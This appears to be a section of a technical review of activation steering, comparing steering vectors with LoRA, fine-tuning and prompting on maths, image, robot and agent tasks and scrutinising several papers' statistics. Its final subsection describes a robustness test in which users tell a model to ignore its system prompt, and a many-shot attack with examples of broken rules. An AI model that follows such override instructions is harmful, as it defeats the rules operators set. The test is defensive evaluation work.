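### Reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward

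Preference pairs and target texts require someone to write or choose the desired output. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) requires only a way to check the final answer. The method adds a trainable vector after every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to 32 vectors containing about 131,000 numbers in total. The steered model writes several solutions to each maths problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise.

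*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives the gradient as

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇log π(y | x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward for solution y to problem x, and b(x) is the average reward of all the solutions sampled for that problem. This is the REINFORCE gradient with a separate baseline for each problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

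After each update, the newly steered model generates the next batch of solutions. Training can therefore build on solutions that were rare at the start, which a single step from the original model cannot do. Repeated optimisation also takes much more compute. The follow-up used 2,048 solutions for each update, 16 for each of 128 problems.

Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, two methods that change weights, using the same kind of training for all three. The table gives accuracy when training and test problems came from the same dataset, either GSM8K or the harder MATH.

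| Test set | Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
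| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

They also trained on each dataset and tested on the other, which gave 16 comparisons. The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five, tied in one and did worse in ten. On average, the vectors scored 1.5 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA scored 0.7 points above it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with steering vectors scored 4 to 7 points below its fully fine-tuned version in every comparison.

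Steering vectors beat full fine-tuning by the widest margin when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. The model scored 1.5% before this training, 40.8% with full fine-tuning and 48.7% with steering. Sinii and colleagues attribute such results to the regularising effect of training so few parameters. But LoRA reached 49.3% in the same test, so the full fine-tuning run may simply have had poor settings. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of settings.

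### Whether the reasoning was already there

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills that the pretrained model already has. This conclusion depends largely on their explicit assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones. A fixed vector contains no information about the problem at hand, so the frozen weights must do the problem-specific calculation. But shifting the activations at every layer can also change what those weights compute, so the right shift might enable the model to reason in a way it never had before.

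Some of the improvement is clearly not new reasoning. The score of 0.6% on school maths problems before training is probably due in large part to the answer format, because a correct answer outside the box gets no credit. The required format alone also made a large difference in the LatentSeek tests.

Scores also depend on how tokens are picked. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six harder maths benchmarks with ordinary sampling and 24.8% with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Steering at every layer raised the sampled score to 42.9%, so greedy decoding alone achieved over a third of that gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy decoding raised the score from 11.7% to 21.5%, compared with 25.8% for the steered model with sampling. Much of the Llama model's gain from training therefore came from choosing more reliably among tokens that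 were already likely.

### What the vectors do in the last two layers

To find out how the vectors work, the follow-up trained a vector at just one layer at a time. For most layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this brought the average score to between 35% and 40%. For the last layer, the score was 29.4%.

No later layer processes the last-layer vector, so it acts directly on the token scores. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token of the solution. When the researchers appended "To" to each prompt and ran the untrained model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and a little over a third of the gain from steering every layer. "To" may help because it tends to begin a worked solution, such as "To find the total, we first…".

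In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to output "Step" and raised the score only from 11.7% to 14.7%. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps acting after the first token, where it may do harm.

The vector at the second-to-last layer did better, reaching 36.9% in the Qwen model. Its effect passes through one more layer, and the researchers added the vector at different points in that layer to test which part mattered. Most of the gain came from the feed-forward step and the direct effect on token scores, rather than from attention. The vector favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may make the model less likely to finish too early. It also favoured line breaks and the markers that begin code comments.

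Adding the vector to the values in one attention head did matter, but some algebra shows that this needn't involve any change in what the head attends to. A head averages the values of different tokens with weights that sum to one. If it gives two tokens weights of 0.3 and 0.7, adding s to both values gives

0.3(a + s) + 0.7(b + s) = 0.3a + 0.7b + s

The head adds the same s whatever its weights are, so this has the same effect as adding a constant vector after attention. A vector trained at that point reached 38.8%.

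The vectors in the middle layers also work well, but their mechanism is less clear. The shift they cause is nearly at right angles to the later layers' vectors when it reaches those layers, so the middle-layer vectors don't just produce the later ones in advance.

### Moving vectors between related models

Vectors trained on one model can work in another with the same architecture and a shared origin. The persona vectors that Cao and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B Chat also steered Vicuna-7B and a Chinese version of the model, two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2.

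Transfer between models was less consistent for reasoning. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the instruction-tuned version from 13.4% to 23.2%, close to the 23.8% it reached with its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.8% to 34.8%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports this one-point drop as a relative gain of −0.34. The figure looks large because that model's own vectors add only three points.

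The prompt template, the fixed text around each problem, also affected transfer. With the template used for the base model, vectors from Llama-3.1-8B raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With another template, the instruction-tuned version scored 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them. The vectors may have been helping the model cope with an unfamiliar template more than helping it reason.

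### Reproducing a tuned image generator

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compares trained vectors with mean differences more directly. A diffusion model makes an image by refining random noise in steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which determines how the noisy image changes. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make these models write requested words legibly, place the right objects in a scene, or produce images that people prefer.

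The researchers took eight publicly available models tuned this way and tried to reproduce each one by adding fixed vectors to its frozen base model. The vectors differ between layers, between image and text tokens, and between early and late steps, but they are the same for every prompt. For the main model, SD3.5-M, they contain 289,000 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that reinforcement learning trained. Training minimises

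L(s) = E‖u_s − u_RL‖²

where u_s is the velocity predicted by the base model with vectors s, and u_RL is the tuned model's velocity. The reward plays no part in this loss. For comparison, the mean-difference vectors are the tuned model's average activations minus the base model's. The table gives the share of the tuned model's reward gain that each method recovered.

| Base model | Reward | Mean difference | Trained vectors |
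|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61% | 91% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, tuned without a KL penalty | 71% | 95% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 22% | 94% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and arrangement | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 65% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79% | 96% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59% | 112% |
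| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Visual reasoning tasks | 61% | 90% |

For the first of these models, the mean difference pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short. Rescaling it to the length of the trained vectors raised its gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the trained vectors. For legible text, the direction was wrong, and the part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the mean difference produced 96% of their gain. Both failures are consistent with Im and Li's theorem, because it covers only the model's activations and not its output.

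Legible text seems an unlikely result for a fixed vector, since each prompt asks for different words. Part of the explanation is that image tokens attend to text tokens. If the vectors shift every text token's key by δ, the fraction m of its attention that an image token gives to text changes to m′, where

m′ / (1 − m′) = [m / (1 − m)] · exp(qᵀδ / √d)

Here q is the image token's query, the vector that the model compares with the keys, and d is its dimension. If the exponential equals 2, the share of a token's attention that goes to text can rise from 20% to 33%. If a token's query is at right angles to δ, its attention doesn't change. The same shift can therefore make some parts of an image depend more on the prompt than others. When Meral and colleagues restricted the image tokens to the unsteered text keys and values, 21% of the gain in legible text remained.

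Reinforcement learning can also find such vectors without a tuned model to copy. Starting from zero on SD3.5-M, it produced vectors that achieved 104% of the tuned model's gain for PickScore and 105% for legible text. In a study with 25 raters, the raters preferred images from these vectors to the base model's images in 62% to 65% of comparisons, and to the tuned models' images in 52%.

Meral and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. To test the vectors on something new, they invented six people and fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on ten images of each. Vectors trained to copy the fine-tuned models recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. Images made with the vectors matched a person's general appearance but often showed a different face. This fits the hypothesis,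 since the vectors did worse when the model had to learn something new. But the base model had never seen these people, and the vectors still recovered most of the measured gain by adding a constant shift. A high recovery rate is therefore not enough to show that the base model already had the ability.

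## Outcome contrasts and credit for actions

Policy gradient steering and repeated optimisation both need gradients through the policy. Subtracting the average activation of bad rollouts from that of good ones is simpler, but Poupart and colleagues argue that it can miss the decision that made the difference. Their argument goes as follows:

- If a policy has no memory, its activation depends only on what it currently observes.
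- Two rollouts that part at a fork share the same observation there, so they also share the same activation h. The contrast at the fork is h − h = 0.
- After the fork the observations differ, so a contrast averaged over whole rollouts is usually not zero.
- Those later differences reflect where the policy ended up, and nothing ties them to the choice at the fork.

A policy gradient doesn't have this problem, because the gradients of log π for the two actions differ even when the activation is the same.

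In the two-action policy used earlier to explain policy gradient steering (PGS), the activation at the decision is (1, 1) and each action has a probability of 50%. Suppose the good action leads to a state with activation (2, 2) and the bad one to a state with activation (0, 0). The contrast between these later states, (2, 2), separates good outcomes from bad ones perfectly, but adding it at the decision gives (3, 3), which raises both actions' scores by 2 and leaves each probability at 50%. Averaging over the whole rollouts, including the decision, gives a contrast of (1, 1), which also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

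If the later activations were instead (2, 0) and (0, 2), the contrast would be (2, −2), and adding half of it would raise the probability of the good action to 88%. If they were (0, 2) and (2, 0), the same procedure would lower it to 12%. So an outcome contrast can happen to favor the right action, but it can also favor the wrong one or have no effect on the choice.

In language models, vectors computed from activations after a choice often seem able to influence such choices. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes activations at the answer letter, after the choice, and the resulting vector still changes which letter the model picks. The directions that represent the position a model has taken are probably similar to those that determine which position it takes.

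### Two routes through a small grid

Poupart and colleagues tested the argument in a gridworld where two routes, one along the top and one along the bottom, lead from a start square to a goal. They trained a small feed-forward network only to reach the goal and picked a preferred route afterwards. For the contrastive methods, they used activations from successful rollouts along the preferred route as positive examples and activations from successful rollouts along the other route as negative examples. They used activations from every step, including the one at the fork.

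They compared CAA, K-Steering (which follows the gradient of a classifier on activations) and COAST, a method for robots that Miao, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026). They chose each method's strength using separate validation data. One test used 20 rollouts from the unsteered policy, and the other used one successful demonstration of each route. The table gives the probability of the preferred route, averaged over five fits.

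| Method | Top preferred, 20 rollouts | Bottom preferred, 20 rollouts | Top preferred, one demonstration per route | Bottom preferred, one demonstration per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| CAA | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| K-Steering | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| PGS | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
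| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

PGS and fine-tuning moved the policy strongly in both directions, while the contrastive methods did about as well as a random vector. PGS edited two layers and the contrastive methods edited one, but this doesn't explain the gap, because PGS still reached 0.81 when it edited only the layer that the contrastive methods used.

CAA moved the policy slightly the wrong way in all four tests. The shifts are smaller than the variation between fits, so they could be due to chance. They could also come from the last move into the goal, which the unsteered policy makes downward on the top route and upward on the bottom route. A contrast of top minus bottom may therefore include some "down minus up", which favours the bottom route at the start square.

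The PGS vector has a similar side effect, because it is the same at every square. In the test with one demonstration per route, it raised the probability of moving up at the start square from 0.42 to 0.73. At the square above the goal, it lowered the probability of moving down, the correct move, from 0.93 to 0.75. The average path grew from 4.36 to 4.51 steps.

Using more rollouts made little difference to PGS. With 4 to 64 rollouts, the probability of the top route ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 and showed no clear trend.

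The experiment confirms that the failure can happen in a setting built to meet every condition of the argument. The policy has no memory, both routes succeed, and a single choice determines the score. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often outcome contrasts fail in other settings, and COAST's results on robots look very different.

### How COAST builds its edit

Miao and colleagues steer policies that control robot arms. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One, π0.5, has a large network that interprets the scene and a smaller "action expert" that produces the movements. The action expert starts with random noise and refines it over ten steps into a short sequence of actions.

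For each task, COAST runs the policy 15 times, records the activations at one layer of the action expert, and sorts them by whether the rollout succeeded. It then fits a matrix called a conceptor to each group:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where R is the covariance matrix of the group's activations, I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. In a direction where the activations have variance λ, the conceptor multiplies a vector's component by

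λ / (λ + a⁻²)

With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. The conceptor therefore keeps the directions in which the group varies a lot and shrinks the rest.

Conceptors have their own versions of the logical operations. NOT C is I − C, and

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

COAST computes "success AND NOT failure", which gives a matrix that mostly keeps what is specific to success. Suppose activations vary widely in one direction in both groups, so both conceptors have a value of 0.9 there. NOT turns the failure value into 0.1, and AND combines this with the success value of 0.9 to give about 0.10. In another direction, only the successes vary widely, so the values are 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure. NOT turns the 0.1 into 0.9, and AND gives about 0.82.

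During a rollout, COAST replaces each activation h by

h ← [(1 − β)I + βC]h

where C is now the combined matrix and β, between 0 and 1, is the strength. With β = 0.3, the component in the shared direction shrinks to 73% of its size and the component in the success direction to 95%. Unlike adding a vector, this edit depends on the current activation.

COAST and CAA use different information from the same rollouts. CAA uses only the difference between the two groups' means. COAST subtracts each group's mean before computing the covariance for that group's conceptor, so it does not use this difference.

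The argument about forks still applies here. In the two-action example, the good rollout has activations (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the bad one has (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both vary by the same amount along the same diagonal, so their conceptors are identical, and the gate is the same whichever action is preferred. The gate shortens (1, 1) but keeps its two numbers equal, so the probability of each action stays at 50%.

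Something similar may have happened in the gridworld. COAST gave the top route a probability of about 0.49 regardless of which route was preferred or how much data it had. A gate that mainly shrinks the activations would have this effect, because smaller activations produce smaller scores, which bring the probabilities closer together.

### COAST's results on robots

Miao and colleagues tested the method on three simulated benchmarks. MetaWorld has short tabletop tasks, LIBERO-10 has longer household tasks, and RoboCasa has kitchens whose layout and objects change between rollouts. They report using 15 rollouts per task for fitting and choosing settings, and 30 separate ones for testing. The fine-tuning baseline learned small changes to the policy's weights from its own successful rollouts. The table shows average success rates for the version of COAST that applies the same gate at every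 refinement step.

| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | CAA | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69% | 53% | 79% | 94% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 40% | 47% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71% | 76% | 71% | 82% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | not tested | 36% | 45% |

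COAST had the highest average in every row. It raised π0.5's average success rate by 40 percentage points on three tasks with a real robot arm, with 15 trials per task. Fine-tuning often made the policy worse, but there was very little data to train on for tasks where the policy rarely succeeded.

The size of these gains is less certain than the table suggests, because the published figures probably come from only 15 rollouts per task. All 30 scores for COAST's three variants with π0.5 on LIBERO-10 are multiples of 1/15. If each score had come from 30 rollouts, about half would be expected to be odd multiples of 1/30. The unsteered scores also exactly match the success counts in the 15 fitting rollouts.

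With so few rollouts, picking the best-scoring setting can greatly inflate the reported success rate. Miao and colleagues say they chose settings on the fitting rollouts, but according to its caption, one results table reports the best score over the whole search. If a policy succeeds 40% of the time and steering does nothing, the best of nine settings tried on 15 rollouts each will still average about 59%. COAST also had more settings to choose from than CAA.

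A control gate with the same amounts of shrinkage as COAST's, but in random directions, shows how much this might matter. Over the 26 MetaWorld tasks with steered π0.5, the random gate lowered average success from 58% to 55%, while COAST raised it to 80%. But on the ten tasks with individually listed results, which mostly had low unsteered scores, the random gate raised success from 36% to 61%. Adding the mean difference gave 50%, and COAST gave 79%. COAST's directions do seem to matter, but on these ten tasks the 18-point gain over the random gate is a fairer estimate of their effect than the 43-point gain over the unsteered policy.

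Miao and colleagues also report that a gate fitted on one task often helps with another. Some of the figures for this transfer can't be right. One task has an unsteered success rate of 60% and a reported gain of 80 points, which would make the steered rate 140%.

### Why contrasts might work on robots

Even with these doubts, COAST probably does help, so some part of the argument about forks must not apply to robots.

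Two rollouts can have the same observation at the fork but different activations. A π0.5 action starts from random noise, and COAST records the activations while the action expert is refining it, so the difference between the activations contains information about the action being formed. π0-FAST generates its actions token by token, so its activations also contain information about the part of the action already generated.

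Such noise can make a contrast assign credit correctly. Suppose the noise changes the activation in the two-action example to (2, 1) half the time and (1, 2) the other half. The policy takes the good action 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The average activation is (1.73, 1.27) before a good action and (1.27, 1.73) before a bad one. The contrast is (0.46, −0.46), which points in the same direction as the PGS vector. AISP's search with random noise relies on the same effect.

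Language-model agents have even more history, because their context contains everything they have done so far, but history alone doesn't make a contrast useful. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four benchmarks in which an agent shops online, carries out household tasks or follows instructions in simulated worlds. CAA vectors averaged over the whole dataset lowered every model's average score, with Qwen3-8B falling from 30.6 to 22.8. Vectors built from contrasts on similar past tasks raised every model's score, with Qwen3-8B reaching 36.3. Another fixed mean-difference method scored 31.9, so CAA's loss may partly reflect how the researchers set it up.

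Zhao and colleagues also have a way to learn from a task that the agent has never completed. Within a failed attempt, they contrast steps that repeat the previous command or cause an error with all the other steps. This assigns blame to particular actions instead of the whole attempt, but it only catches obvious mistakes, so a step that looked sensible but ruined the attempt still counts as good.

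The kind of failure may also matter. In the gridworld, both routes reach the goal and the score depends on one choice. A robot that fails to put a mug in a microwave has usually tried the right action but done it badly, perhaps by approaching the handle at a slightly wrong angle. No single choice decides the outcome of such a rollout, and the policy can often still correct the error. A direction that describes the later states is then useful, because the edit also acts in those states. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) points out that an edit to a robot policy changes later observations as well as the current action.

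The choice of policies fits this explanation. For MetaWorld and LIBERO-10, Miao and colleagues used versions of π0.5 from early in fine-tuning, after 5,000 and 2,000 of 30,000 steps, because the finished versions rarely fail. These early versions had partly learned the tasks but performed them unreliably. In another test, the gate only suppressed directions typical of failure, on four tasks where π0-FAST had never succeeded in 16 attempts. The best settings reached success rates of 38%, 12%, 6% and 0%. These gates had no successes to contrast with the failures, so they can't have learned which choice leads to success. However, with so few attempts, only the 38% is clearly more than luck.

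The last candidate is the use of many directions instead of one. Miao and colleagues attribute COAST's advantage over CAA to this, and they find that the activations that distinguish success from failure occupy several dimensions. But COAST's failure in the gridworld shows that more directions don't help when the fork contributes nothing. The CAA vectors in their experiments may also have been too weak. They had length 1 and a strength of at most 1, so they could move an activation by at most 1 unit. If a typical activation has a length of 30, a gate with β = 0.1 can move it by up to 3 units.

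A single direction can also work well on robots. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered a fully trained π0.5 in scenes with unfamiliar layouts or backgrounds. They collected up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts per task and trained linear classifiers to tell them apart. They labeled a failed rollout as failure only from the point where the gripper left the space the successful rollouts had passed through. Adding one classifier's weights at each layer raised the average success rate over 15 tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%, with 150 rollouts per task.

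Lei and colleagues choose the direction's sign by experiment rather than assuming that it points from failure to success. They warn that a direction can separate the two without controlling behaviour. They first try one sign at five strengths, with 20 rollouts at each. If success keeps falling as the strength increases, they try the other sign. These trials take at least 100 rollouts per task, five times as many as the classifier needed. The classifiers suggest a direction, but the returns from new rollouts determine its sign, so part of the credit assignment happens by trial and error.

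The most likely explanation is a combination of noise in the activations and failures that the policy can still correct. No experiment has separated the two. One way to do so would be to run COAST on a robot task with two equally successful routes. If COAST could make the robot prefer one route, correcting poor execution couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Values that the policy does not use

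In the gridworld, the activation at the fork contained no information about which route the policy would take. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a different gap: activations from before the agent acts contain information about which action is better, but the agent often doesn't use it.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a five-by-five map and sees only the neighbouring squares. Its prompt includes a record of everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a written request and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for its purchase.

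Luo and colleagues gave each possible action a value. In Grid, the value is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal after the move, with unexplored squares treated as free. In WebShop, it is the average reward over 40 continuations sampled after the agent clicks a product. They trained linear probes to predict which action has the higher value. The table compares the probes with the agents' own choices.

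| Model | Grid: probe right, agent wrong | Grid: agent right, probe wrong | WebShop: probe right, agent wrong | WebShop: agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In Grid, the agent was right and the probe wrong at no more than 1.8% of states. Where an obstacle forces a detour, the probes also beat a rule based on Manhattan distance (the number of steps to the goal without obstacles), so they detect more than the goal's position. However, unlike the agent, a probe learns from correct answers. Its success shows that the information is available in a simple form, but not that the model has compared the actions and ignored the result.

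Luo and colleagues then tested whether changing this information changes the agent's choice. Steering along the probe's direction just far enough to change the probe's output by a chosen amount had little effect on the agent at any layer. Larger edits in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how activations normally change when values change. It fits a matrix B that minimises

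Σ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where Δvᵢ is a difference in value, Δhᵢ the accompanying difference in activation, wᵢ a weight for each comparison, and λ limits the size of B. In Grid, each comparison uses two prompts that differ only in whether one square is blocked. In WebShop, it uses two products on the same page. To steer, they choose a change in value δv and add a multiple of Bδv.

In WebShop, the value difference is a single number. With equal weights, the solution is

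B = Σ ΔvᵢΔhᵢ / (Σ Δvᵢ² + λ)

This is a contrastive vector that gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in value. If every difference is 1 and λ is small, it is the ordinary mean difference. But it contrasts the available actions before the choice, so it avoids the problem with forks. Its advantage over the probe also matches earlier results on truthfulness and utility, where mean differences steered better than probe weights.

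Natural Value Transport shifted preferences towards the higher-valued action more consistently than the probe's direction did, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same length nor edits that scrambled what the method had learned reproduced the pattern. Luo and colleagues then used the method during whole episodes, using a probe to choose which action to favour.

| Model | Grid success | Grid episodes with a loop | WebShop reward |
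|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Every result improved, but the Grid test had only 100 maps, so the smaller gains there could be due to chance. When a move would hit a known obstacle or leave the map, the Grid controller replaced it with the probe's best valid move. If the unsteered agent didn't get the same correction, some of the improvement came from the correction rather than the edit. The whole-episode tests also lack a comparison with random edits or the probe's direction.

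Even with the edits, the agents did not act on everything the probes could read from their activations. For Qwen2.5-7B in Grid, the probe identified the best move at about 98% of states, but the steered agent reached the goal on only 30% of maps. Making the probe's preferred move directly would probably have worked much better. Luo and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know whether changing the activations would change the agent's own choice.

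## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

People can usually change a language model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it. Several steering papers compare steering with one of these alternatives, as Panickssery and colleagues did with system prompts, but each used its own models, behaviours and wording. Since 2025, other researchers have run many methods on the same tests. Prompting beat all the early steering methods on average. The few steering methods that have since beaten prompting on a benchmark need much more training than mean-difference steering does.

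### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The tests used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. Each set of 144 examples cost less than a cent.

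The steered model then answered everyday instructions, and GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2: C for including the concept, I for relevance to the instruction and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0. An answer that gets 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for relevance scores 1.5.

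For every concept, Wu and colleagues tried each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the strength that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write a prompt for each concept and put that prompt before the instruction.

The last column of the table shows how well most of the methods detect the concept in text. It gives the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance.

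| Method | Steering, 2B (layer 20) | Steering, 9B (layer 20) | Steering, average of four layers | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.714 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
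| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Probe weights | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained on example responses | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting's lead comes mainly from the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well as prompting. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but like other forms of ReFT, it edits activations rather than weights. It also acts at several layers, while the vectors act at one. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely.

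Probes again detected concepts well, about as well as the mean difference did, but steered poorly, with a steering score less than half as high. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected the concept, instead of the one with the matching description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

The mean difference may have been at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the vector for every concept also includes any difference in style between the two models.

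### Preference training narrows the gap

Reference-free preference steering (RePS), from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trains a vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction. One response, y_c, includes the concept, and the other, y, is an ordinary answer. With the vector added, training raises

Δ = (β / |y_c|) log p_v(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log p_v(y | x)

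through the loss −log σ(Δ). Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and β is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for y exceeds its log-probability for y_c, or 1 if that is larger. A second loss term does the reverse. It removes the activation's positive component along the vector and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer.

Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO, the earlier preference method, constrains the vector by comparing the steered model with the unsteered one, which would almost never answer a programming question with a reply about the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS drops the comparison and gives unlikely responses more weight. Suppose an ordinary response and a response with the concept each have 100 tokens, and their log-probabilities are −60 and −160. The weight β is then 100, and the loss pushes the response with the concept up 100 times as hard as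 it pushes the ordinary one down. In such cases RePS is close to ordinary training on the example responses with the concept.

The table compares prompting with single vectors trained in three ways. The two larger models are from the Gemma 3 series and were tested on 100 concepts.

| Model and layer | Prompt | BiPO vector | Vector trained on example responses | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
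| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| 12B | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| 27B | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beat prompting only at layer 10 of the smallest model. At layer 20 of the 2B and 9B models, and at the one layer tested in each larger model, it reached 82% or 83% of the prompting score. Both methods score higher on larger models, so this nearly constant ratio means a wider gap in points.

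Training on preferences accounts for only part of the progress since AxBench. At layer 20 of the 2B model, a vector trained on example responses scored 0.001 in AxBench and 0.568 in Wu and colleagues' later paper, with the same kind of loss and essentially the same edit. For the later paper, they varied the steering strength at random during training and searched over 72 combinations of settings. Switching to the RePS loss then added 0.04. A steering method's poor score can therefore be due more to its settings than to the method itself.

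### Resisting users who want the opposite

Wu and colleagues also used the vectors to keep a concept out of answers to prompts that called for that concept. To measure this, they replaced the concept score with 2 minus that score. A system prompt forbidding the concept scored higher than a RePS vector on every model, for example 1.258 versus 1.031 on the 27B model.

The results were different when users told the model to ignore its system prompt, in a test using 20 rules that a program can check. On the 27B model, the system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. The prompt's score fell steadily as model size increased. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to disregard earlier ones.

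The paper concludes that steering was more robust on all four models, but the result depends on the layer. On the 9B model, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31, compared with 0.561 for the better prompt. In a second attack, the user's message contained many examples of broken rules. On the 12B model, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed first and about as well as one placed last.

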